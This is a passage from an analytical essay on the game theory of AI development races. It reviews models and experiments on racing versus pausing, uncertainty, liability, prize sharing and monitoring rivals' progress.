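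In long races, by contrast, safe behaviour may spread even where taking more risk would raise the average payoff. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases. That conclusion is weak for AI, because they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out most of the people an AI disaster would hurt.

### What people do when the end is hidden

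In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a related game on people recruited online. Of 471 recruits, 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing one other company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round.

Safe development moved a company forward one step and Unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 points to Safe's 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 to Safe's 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so it averaged nine rounds. The company in front won 100 points, or 50 if the two were level.

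A company that won or tied could then have a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a nine-round race, two companies that always choose Safe would get 59 points each. Two that always choose Unsafe would expect 61 points each if the maximum risk is 10%, but only 27 if it is 60% and 7 if it is 90%. In the two riskier groups, then, both companies do much worse if they race than if they both stay safe. But a company that chooses Unsafe once, against a rival that never does, would win the whole prize instead of half. Even in the 90% group, it faces only a 10% chance of a setback for doing so.

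That temptation may help explain the main result, which was not what the researchers had predicted. They registered in advance the hypothesis that people would be safer with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and found no difference. Nor did people's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, predict their choices. Unsafe play was somewhat more common in the 10% group, which the researchers added later. (One figure caption gives the opposite direction, but the test statistics and the regressions agree that Unsafe play was highest at 10%.)

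Fernández Domingos and Han's more interesting findings come from analyses they had not planned. People were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so, and in one model their odds of choosing it more than doubled. The link was weaker and narrowly missed the usual standard of significance in the form of analysis they had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline. Some of the link may therefore reflect pairs that settled into Unsafe play together.

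The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant and did not hold up when the analysis left out each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

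The experiment also can't show whether short timelines encourage racing, because every group faced the same hidden horizon. Testing that would require varying the chance that the race ends. Experiments with ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemmas have varied the chance of another round, and a 2018 survey of them by Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette found that people cooperate more when that chance is higher. This is the best experimental support for the common argument that short timelines encourage racing, though the games had small payments and no equivalent of AGI.

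*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) repeated the race with language models, using the same hidden horizon. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

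GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but its choices depended very little on its rival's last move, which best predicted people's choices. Telling models to be risk-seeking instead of cautious raised their rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, so the rates in the table are weak evidence of any fixed attitude to safety.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not in the table. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. These results are a reason to be cautious about using language models to simulate a race between governments, and they provide almost no evidence about the effect of timelines.

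### Which game is it?

The argument about timelines is much weaker if the AI race isn't a prisoner's dilemma. In a coordination game, restraint can be an equilibrium even in a single round, where no one can be punished later for racing.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has argued for years that people mistake racing behaviour for evidence of an incentive to race. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares AI developers to chess champions playing aggressively at an event that isn't a tournament. The champions' determination to win doesn't show that there is a prize for winning. Likewise, companies may be hurrying to build AI even though hurrying is bad even for them. In an earlier essay in Time, she argued that individual researchers and investors may care far more than the public does whether Meta beats Microsoft, so describing AI as an arms race can serve their interests at everyone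 else's expense.

The objection can be put as a simple condition. Suppose that a country builds a superintelligence while its rival holds back. With probability *d* it loses control, which costs it *H*, and otherwise it gains *V*. Building is then worse for it than a world in which nobody builds if

*d* > *V* / (*V* + *H*).

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of losing control is enough to make the race a coordination game. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be for the rival to win, because that matters only if the rival is expected to build.

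Abraham and colleagues reach a less hopeful condition partly because they mean something different by restraint. In their model AGI always arrives, and restraint only makes its development safer. A country that holds back still risks coming second, so a larger first-mover advantage makes cooperation less attractive. A government could reasonably see a dilemma in this kind of restraint but not in the agreement Katzke and Futerman have in mind, under which nobody builds superintelligence.

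An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes the opposite view, arguing that states will race even if catastrophe is likely because they regard certain defeat as worse. But defeat is certain only if the rival races. The argument therefore gives a state a reason to race against a rival that is racing, and a state in a coordination game would have that reason too.

Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts from the prisoner's dilemma to model the United States and China. In its single-round game, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated play suggests that a longer future does not necessarily help. Conditions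 for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

The best reply to Grace's objection is that a coordination game can still end in a race if the rivals don't trust each other enough. In the single-round version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, a country should hold back only if its confidence that the rival will do the same is greater than

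(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) / *c*.

With the earlier numbers and *c* at 20, that is 16/20, or 80%. If the harm doubles to 40, the figure falls to 40%. But a government that takes the danger very seriously may still race if it suspects that its rival sees little danger, because such a rival has no reason of its own to hold back.

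## Does uncertainty favour waiting or moving first?

A developer that is unsure about its next system may learn more by waiting, since further testing could show whether the system is safe or what it is worth. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* sets out real options theory, which puts a value on waiting. It treats the chance to invest like a financial option, the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. Under this theory, a company with no rivals usually does better to wait when the future is very uncertain. If it has a rival, the answer depends on whether the company can still gain after waiting and whether waiting makes anyone safer.

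### The value of waiting

Suppose a company can release a system now at a cost of 100, which it can't get back. In a year it will learn whether the system is worth 200 or 40, and it considers the two equally likely. If it releases now, it expects a profit of 20 (half of 200, plus half of 40, minus 100).

If it waits, it can choose to release the system only if the news is good. It then gains 100 half the time and nothing the other half, so its expected gain is 50, or about 45 in today's money at a discount rate of 10%. Waiting is better because it avoids the loss of 60 in the bad case. The table shows how the result changes with the range of possible values when the average stays at 120.

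| Possible values | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| 130 or 110 | 20 | 18 |
| 200 or 40 | 20 | 45 |
| 240 or 0 | 20 | 64 |

In the first row, the company would release the system whatever it learned, so waiting only delays the profit. In the other two rows, the news could change the decision, and a wider range makes that news more valuable.

The same reasoning applies when an investment's value rises and falls at random without any trend. The company should then wait until the value reaches

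*β* / (*β* − 1)

times the cost, where *β* = ½(1 + √(1 + 8*r*/*σ*²)), *r* is the interest rate and *σ* is the volatility, or how much the value fluctuates in a year. At an interest rate of 5%, the company should wait until the investment is worth 1.4 times its cost if volatility is 10%, and 3.3 times its cost if volatility is 40%.

All of this assumes that the opportunity will still be there. In the example with values of 200 and 40, waiting is worse than releasing now if there is more than a 56% chance that a rival will release a similar system during the year and take the whole market. The rival faces the same choice, so each company wants to release just before the other. If one plans to release in December, the other should plan for November, and the first should then plan for October. They keep moving their dates earlier until releasing the system barely covers its cost and the value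 of waiting is gone.

### When both rivals hold back

Competition doesn't always lead to this result. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) models two firms competing for a patent whose value fluctuates at random. Either firm can pay a fixed cost to start research, and then has a constant chance per year of making the discovery. The first to make it gets the patent, and the other gets nothing.

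The firm that starts research first has no competition for a while, but its rival then starts sooner because it could now lose the patent at any moment. If a firm expects its rival to respond this quickly, it may prefer not to start first. Both firms then wait until the patent is valuable enough to justify two competing projects.

The table applies her formulas to a case with an interest rate of 5%, a 10% yearly chance of discovery for each active firm, and no trend in the patent's value. It shows the patent value at which research starts, as a multiple of the cost of starting.

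| Volatility | Firm with no rival | First firm in a race | Second firm in a race | Both firms, if they wait together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8 | 1.7 | 3.6 | not an equilibrium |
| 50% | 6.4 | 2.5 | 6.1 | 10.7 |

At 20% volatility, a plan to wait together fails because each firm could gain by starting early. At 50%, it can succeed, and the two firms wait longer than a firm with no rival would. The article's working-paper version, Weeds (2000), also reports from numerical analysis that joint waiting becomes more likely as volatility rises or as the chance of a quick discovery falls. The second effect gives some support to the argument that short timelines encourage racing, since a quick discovery leaves a rival little time to respond.

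High uncertainty makes it possible for both firms to wait in this model, but the race remains an equilibrium at both levels of volatility. Weeds expects the firms to wait because they would both do better, and she calls starting early purely out of fear of the rival "somewhat irrational". Governments that distrust each other may still start early for that reason. Her model also doesn't include a disaster, since the most a firm can lose is the money it spent on research.

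### A disaster that strikes both

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, adds the possibility of a disaster to the race. He asks why the United States and China are speeding up when real options theory seems to favour delay with stakes this uncertain. This is less puzzling than he suggests, because racing was already an equilibrium in Weeds's model at high volatility. But his explanation is useful because it shows how a danger can fail to deter anyone.

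In his model two countries can each deploy AGI, and the first to do so is the leader. The symbols are:

- *V* is the value of AGI if it is safe.
- *I* is the leader's cost of deploying it.
- *π* is the chance that it is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research.
- *D* is the harm that each country suffers if it isn't safe.
- *S* is the share of the value that goes to the follower.

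The leader expects

(1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

and the follower expects

*SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

Suppose *V* is 40, *I* is 10, *π* is 80%, *D* is 200 and the leader takes everything. The leader then expects −18 (32 − 40 − 10) and the follower expects −40. A country would rather lead than follow, although it would get 0 if nobody deployed AGI.

Doubling the harm to 400 makes both countries worse off but doesn't change their preference. The leader then expects −58 and the follower −80, and the difference is still 22. The expected harm is the same for both, so it disappears when one payoff is subtracted from the other:

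(1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*.

A country would therefore rather lead than follow if *V* is above *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), which is 12.5 in this example. Deploying AGI is worth more than having no AGI only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*), which is 62.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. There, each country deploys AGI at an expected loss because it expects to lose even more if the other deploys first.

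The harm cancels because the follower's payoff is calculated as if the other country deploys AGI at the same moment, with the same chance of disaster. Holding back can then change only who causes the disaster. That assumption doesn't hold for nuclear weapons, which Tan uses as a comparison. A country that doesn't launch a first strike in a nuclear standoff keeps the peace and survives, so its payoff from waiting is about 0. The harm then no longer cancels, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

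If a country in the suicide region were sure its rival would never deploy AGI, it would hold back too, because 0 is better than −18. The region is therefore a coordination game at any single moment. But restraint is harder to sustain over time if both countries expect AGI to eventually become safe or valuable enough to be worth deploying. Each would then want to deploy it just before the other, and the deployment date would move earlier, as it did for the two companies.

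#### Beliefs about safety

The harm stops cancelling if a country thinks that it is more careful than its rival. In the example, suppose that it gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Leading then has an additional benefit of

*D* × (0.8 − 0.7) = 20.

Tan calls this the saviour premium. It grows with *D*, so the country that fears disaster most has the strongest reason to hurry. If both countries think they are the more careful one, both have this reason, and at least one of them is wrong. The same term gives a country that trusts its rival's safety work more than its own a reason to let the rival go first, though Tan doesn't develop this point.

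Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", meaning a serious accident short of catastrophe, would do little to stop the race. That is true in his model if the accident only makes countries expect a worse disaster, because *D* cancels. But an accident could also make them less confident that AGI will be safe, which would lower *π*, and *π* does not cancel. In the example, each country would prefer following to leading if it thought AGI had less than a 25% chance of being safe. So a warning shot could stop the race, but it would have to change countries' beliefs by a very large amount.

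#### What restores waiting

Tan's main proposals change what the leader gains or loses. The first is private liability, which makes the leader pay an additional penalty if its system causes a disaster. The follower doesn't pay, so the penalty doesn't cancel. Tan gives a formula for the smallest penalty that would eliminate the suicide region, but the formula doesn't follow from his equations. When the winner takes everything, the formula gives a penalty of zero, whereas setting his two thresholds equal gives a penalty equal to *D*. In the example, the leader would have to pay 200 on top of the 200 it already loses.

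This makes liability look much less practical than Tan's formula implies. No government or company could pay a penalty on that scale after a disaster that destroyed it, so a regulator would have to collect the money beforehand, and no such regulator exists for states.

The second proposal is to share AGI's value between the countries. If the follower receives half, neither country has any reason to deploy first, and in the example a share of about 44% is enough to eliminate the suicide region. One mechanism is a windfall clause, in which a developer promises in advance to share very large profits. However, profits are easier to divide than military power, and Tan's argument that the race is winner-takes-all rests partly on military power.

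He also expects a country to wait if it can verify that its rival is far from AGI, though a country that is falling behind might rush out an unsafe system when it sees the leader about to finish.

We can learn little from Tan's model about the effect of uncertainty. Tan assumes the value of AGI is volatile, but volatility appears in neither of his thresholds. Both compare payoffs at a single moment, so they leave out the value of learning more, which is the reason for waiting in real options theory.

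### Pacing the frontier

A country in Tan's model takes one irreversible step, but AI companies can speed up, slow down or stop many times. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this kind of choice in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which they wrote in September, after Amodei had called for slower development. They ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily.

Each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold, but while it is above, a disaster can happen at any time, with a hazard rate that stays the same or rises as the company moves further above the threshold. A disaster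 permanently ends both companies' profits.

A company's profit rises by *α* for each unit of its own capability and falls by *β* for each unit of its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both earn more when both advance.

#### A constant hazard

The model is easiest to follow when the hazard is a constant *λ* whenever capability is ahead of safety. Suppose that both companies start exactly at the safety threshold. If both race, their profits grow at *α* − *β*, but they face the hazard from then on. With a discount rate of *r*, and taking current profit as 1, each company's future profits are worth

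1 / (*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)).

If both pace, they advance at speed *g* and stay level with safety. Their profits grow more slowly, at *g*(*α* − *β*), but there is no danger, and the future is worth

1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).

Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing if

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The right side is the growth the companies give up by pacing. If safety advances at half the maximum speed and *α* − *β* is 0.1, they give up 5% growth per period, so pacing is worth it if the hazard is at least 5% per period. With a discount rate of 15%, for example, both paths are worth 10 at a hazard of 5%. At a hazard of 10%, pacing is still worth 10 but racing is worth 6.7.

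This condition compares two futures in which the companies act together. Each company controls only its own speed, so the condition doesn't show that a company would choose to pace. Whether it would depends on two equilibrium cutoffs, shown here with *α* at 0.3 and *β* at 0.2.

| Hazard per period | Racing is an equilibrium | Pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Yes | No |
| 5% to 15% | Yes | Yes |
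| Above 15% | No | Yes |

The lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), equals the hazard at which pacing together is worth as much as racing together. Either company can secure at least the payoff from racing together by racing alone, because its rival can at best keep up. If racing together is worth more than pacing together, a company will therefore abandon any plan to pace. Above the cutoff, a company that starts racing can expect its rival to chase it, so it gains nothing lasting.

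Racing stops being an equilibrium only at the upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*. A company that slows down while its rival races gives up the full benefit of its own progress and still suffers from its rival's. The danger must therefore be greater to justify slowing down alone. Between the cutoffs, the companies are in a coordination game.

Threats of retaliation don't lower the first cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that use the grim trigger strategy described earlier. For hazards up to the upper cutoff, permanent pacing works under the same condition as before, because the threat deters only if a race is worse than pacing.

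Faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier, because the companies give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall from 5% to 1% and from 15% to 3%. This assumes that safety research advances at the same speed whatever the companies do. If safety researchers need more capable models to make progress, slower development would also slow their research.

#### When capability is already ahead

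A pause is less attractive if capability is already far above the safety threshold, because existing systems remain dangerous until safety catches up and the companies give up growth in the meantime. With the same numbers and a hazard of 10%, two equally advanced companies would pause if safety needed up to about 3.2 periods to catch up. If it needed longer, they would race, even in the equilibrium that favours pacing. Delaying a pause can therefore remove the companies' own incentive to slow down, even though the danger has not fallen.

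The numbers above are only illustrations, and 10% growth is low for AI companies in 2026. If racing together tripled both companies' profits every year, the first cutoff would be a hazard of about 55% a year. That figure is too pessimistic, because the formula assumes that profits triple forever, which is impossible for any company. Even so, companies growing this fast would slow down out of self-interest only if they saw a very high risk.

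The model also counts a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies would pace at lower hazards if they cared about the harm to everyone else. Cooperation between companies that don't care about that harm can be dangerous, because if they are patient enough, they can take turns running ahead of safety and both earn more than they would by pacing.

### Why the two models disagree

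A disaster hurts both sides in both models, but the prospect of one deters only the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's, because they can reduce the danger by holding back. The danger in that model depends on the most capable system, so a leader that pauses stops the danger from growing and gives safety time to catch up. This lowers the leader's own risk, at least until its rival overtakes it. In Tan's model, holding back doesn't reduce the danger, because the rival immediately deploys a system with the same chance of disaster.

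The size of the lead therefore matters a lot. If two companies are level and one will race whatever happens, the other can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because its rival will advance the most capable system just as fast. Fudenberg and Koh's model then gives much the same result as Tan's.

A leader's decision to slow down depends mostly on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company has a small lead and capability is level with safety. Racing at once is worth 0.345 per unit of current profit. Slowing down is worth 0.340 if both companies race once the rival catches up, so the leader should race. If both companies pace from then on, slowing down is worth 0.370, so slowing down is better.

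In October 2026 the best public models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had nearly equal scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If their unreleased models are just as close, a pause by one company would have little effect on the frontier, so Tan's assumption fits companies acting alone better. An agreement among all three would be closer to Fudenberg and Koh's joint pacing, as long as other developers were too far behind to overtake them soon.

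### Four strategic worlds

Neither model lets both a developer's lead and the importance of winning vary continuously. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) does, in a model of two countries that choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025.

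A country that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, while a country that pauses accepts none but is more likely to lose. The catastrophe costs both countries *C*, measured against a safe win worth 1. The outcome also depends on how far ahead the frontrunner is and on the winner's advantage *W*, which is 1 if the winner takes everything. Four kinds of situation, or "worlds", can result:

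- **Preemption:** both countries race, because they fear losing more than they fear catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- **Trust:** the countries are in a coordination game, so each will pause only if it expects the other to.
- **Subversion:** the frontrunner pauses, and the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.
- **Safe Harmony:** both pause, because racing isn't worth the risk.

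In this model, *σ* is what Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty. They compare values of 0.1 and 0.2 and find that the higher one leaves more room for a pause. The table shows how bad a catastrophe has to be, using the formulas in their appendix with *W* set to 1.

| *σ* | Level countries: joint pause becomes an equilibrium | Level countries: each pauses whatever the other does | Frontrunner leads by 0.3: joint pause becomes an equilibrium |
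|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | *C* = 1.6 | *C* = 8.9 | *C* = 3.9 |
| 0.2 | *C* = 0.8 | *C* = 2.2 | *C* = 1.9 |

When countries are level in the race and *σ* is at its lower value, a joint pause is possible once losing control is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Doubling *σ* halves that threshold. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 has nearly the same effect, which supports Tan's case for sharing the prize.

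In Roussel and colleagues' model, a larger *σ* makes the result depend more on luck and less on who is ahead, which reduces the benefit of cutting corners. They explain the effect of *σ* differently, saying that countries are less eager to race if they aren't sure that superintelligence is possible. That explanation doesn't match the equations, in which one of the two countries always wins, however large *σ* is. Uncertainty about who will win favours a pause in this model, but that isn't evidence about what uncertainty over timelines would do.

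The word "moratorium" in the paper's title is also misleading. In the model, if two countries pause, one of them still builds a superintelligence, and does so without risk. This is closer to slow and careful development than to the ban the Future of Life Institute wants. A real pause might end with nobody having the technology, or with a winner whose system is still dangerous.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, and they cite open letters, opinion polls, new safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Polls and letters also don't show how a government would weigh a catastrophe against defeat by a rival, which is what *C* measures.

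### What is uncertain in each model

The models can't be added up into a single verdict, because "uncertainty" means something different in each of them.

| Model | What is uncertain | Effect of greater uncertainty | When AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixit and Pindyck | The future value of an investment | Favours waiting | Not included |
| Weeds | The value of a patent, and when a firm discovers it | A more volatile value makes joint waiting possible, but a race can still happen | Not included, but each active firm has a constant yearly chance of discovery |
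| Tan | The value of AGI, and whether it is safe | Volatility doesn't affect the thresholds | Whenever a country deploys it |
| Fudenberg and Koh | When a disaster happens, at a hazard both companies know | Not examined, though a higher hazard favours pacing | Never, because capability keeps growing |
| Roussel and colleagues | Which country wins | Favours a pause | No date, because the game has one round |

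None of these models contains a realistic distribution of arrival dates. A realistic one would have a long tail, change as forecasters learn more, and depend on how hard the developers race. The models therefore can't show whether a government should race or wait if it is unsure whether to expect arrival in 2027 or 2050.

They also leave out uncertainty about how dangerous the systems are, which can reverse the result. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, with a discount rate of 15%, *α* − *β* at 0.1 and *g* at 0.5, joint racing is worth 6.7 and joint pacing is worth 10 if both companies know that the hazard is 10%. If the hazard is instead equally likely to be 0 or 20%, the average is still 10%, but racing is worth 20 with no hazard and 4 with a hazard of 20%. Its average value is therefore 12, which is more than the value of pacing. The uncertainty makes racing more profitable because the companies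 would earn so much if there turned out to be no danger.

Real options theory explains what is missing from this comparison. The companies pace for ever without learning anything, so they never find out whether they could safely have gone faster. Suppose instead that safety research reveals the true hazard after *T* periods, and that the companies then race if it is 0 and keep pacing if it is 20%. Starting with pacing is now worth

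10 + 5*e*^(−0.1*T*).

This is more than 12 if *T* is less than about nine periods. If research takes longer than that to find the answer, companies that care only about profit do better by racing from the start.

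## Does knowing a rival's progress reduce the danger?

Companies that slow down while researchers study the danger will want to know what their rivals are doing. Better information ought to help, because a government that wrongly believes it is behind may rush for no reason, and an agreement to slow down won't last if nobody can tell who is breaking it. But a careful developer that learns the race is close may decide it has to take more risks.

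### A race in which the highest score wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early formal argument that information can make an AI race more dangerous. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome, because its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

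A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team has to cut its own safety to *s* − *Δ* to draw level. Winning that way would be worth *s* − *Δ* to it, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

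*s* ≤ *Δ* / *e*.

The leader takes as many precautions as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.8 chooses a safety level of 80%. A team that leads by 0.1 chooses only 10%, which leaves a 90% chance of disaster.

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, because otherwise it would probably lose. But a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too, which is fairly unlikely when capabilities vary widely. When everyone's capability is public, a race becomes dangerous whenever the top two teams are close, which happens more often than all the teams being weak.

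Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that don't even know their own capability. A company can be in this position if it knows its staff and budget but not how hard AGI is to build. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity | Maximum capability *µ* | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
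| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but in the last row public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, because the teams are less hostile and capability matters less compared with cutting corners. The paper's "curse of too much information" is therefore not a general rule, even in this model.

Extra competitors can matter more than extra information. With five teams instead of two, and the other numbers as in the first row, the chance of disaster is 60% if no team has any information and 67% in the other two cases.

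### When a small lead doesn't guarantee victory

The highest score always wins in this model, so even a tiny lead is decisive. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model but let the weaker side win sometimes. If a country is ahead by *k* after subtracting each side's precautions, its chance of winning is

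1 / (1 + *e*^(−*mk*))

where *e* is now the mathematical constant (about 2.718) and *m* is what they call decisiveness. If *m* is 5, a lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 92%. If *m* is 0, the winner is a coin toss. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches the earlier model, in which the leader always wins.

Take two countries with an enmity of 0.9 that know each other's capabilities. If they are level, each chooses a safety level of

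2 / (*m* × enmity)

or 1 if that is smaller. When *m* is 5 this gives 44%, so the chance of disaster is 56%.

If one country is instead 0.8 ahead in capability, it chooses a safety level of 91% and wins 77% of the time. The country behind chooses only 35%. The overall chance of disaster falls to 22%, and about two-thirds of that comes from the chance that the country behind wins.

| Decisiveness *m* | Chance of disaster if level | Chance of disaster if 0.8 apart |
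|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 12% |
| 5 | 56% | 22% |
| No limit | 100% | 11% |

These calculations use the article's formulas with invented inputs. They show why revealing capabilities can have opposite effects. Rivals compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut their precautions sharply if they discover they are close.

Which effect is larger on average depends on decisiveness, *m*. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. When *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

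Decisiveness can also rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody knew how much extra effort would help. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and both secrecy and spending had risen. A disclosure that would have calmed rivals early in such a race might alarm them near the end.

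In this model, uncertainty about research makes developers more careful because skipping precautions doesn't reliably win the race. It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is, since companies can predict a larger AI model's training loss much better than its abilities.

Hostility makes the model less reassuring about distant rivals. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy risky technologies, finds that a moderately hostile country that is behind uses the technology only if it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work in which a wider gap raises the risk if the rivals are very hostile.

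The other complication is that the loser's system may also be dangerous. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the chance of disaster in their model, everyone takes fewer precautions, because each side's caution slows only itself while the benefit is shared. This is probably closer to how AI companies compete, since those that are behind release powerful systems too.

### Hidden progress and slow detection

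In these models, each side chooses only once, so there is no agreement to monitor. In a repeated contest, developers also need information to tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

Monitoring is difficult partly because companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to the pacing model described earlier, in which two companies stay level with a safety threshold as it rises. In this version, a company's progress stays hidden for a fixed lag, and only released systems earn profits or create danger. A company that secretly starts racing builds a lead before its rival can respond. A longer lag allows a larger lead, which makes racing more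 tempting.

The table uses the numbers from the earlier example, with a discount rate of 15%, and gives the longest lag at which joint pacing is still an equilibrium.

| Hazard per period | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None, even with no lag |
| 6% | 1 period |
| 10% | 5.8 periods |
| 14% | 18 periods |
| 15% or more | Any lag |

Prompt information about a rival's progress matters at intermediate hazards, especially when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Monitoring can't help at a very low hazard, because both companies prefer to race anyway, and they don't need it at a very high one. The hazards in the table are per period, the time in which two racing companies' profits grow by about 10%. For companies whose profits triple every year, a period is roughly a month, so the hazards would be monthly.

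Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and report on models it hasn't released. METR's study of Anthropic was similar, but rivals could learn less from it because Anthropic withheld much of the evidence.

Fast detection also has a drawback. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines a different choice, that of when to stop for good. Each of two companies advances at full speed until it decides to stop, and a disaster can strike only while the more advanced company is still developing.

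If each company immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by the point at which a company would not want to continue even if its rival's technology stopped advancing. A company that stops there knows that its rival will notice and, having no further reason to race, stop too.

This reasoning can fail when companies are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. A company that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster detection removes that equilibrium, but each company would still prefer to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

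Each company may also suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh find that with low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the companies may stop immediately or race for ever, and better monitoring can temporarily make things worse. A company then loses less by waiting for confirmation, so one that would have stopped unconditionally may wait for its rival to stop first. Once detection is fast enough, immediate stopping is an equilibrium again.

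Partly improving monitoring may therefore not help. An agreement that sets a date for both companies to stop might reduce the temptation to wait, though they would still have to trust each other to keep to it.

### Two overestimated rivals

Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss two twentieth-century races in which the United States badly overestimated its rival. Both races are useful tests of the idea that accurate information makes a race less dangerous.

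The first rival in the race for an atomic bomb was Germany, where chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. Scientists in Britain and the United States feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. By 1944, spending on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build one, had grown to 0.4% of the country's GDP. Its scientists went ahead despite Edward Teller's fear that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but some of the scientists remained worried until after the first test.

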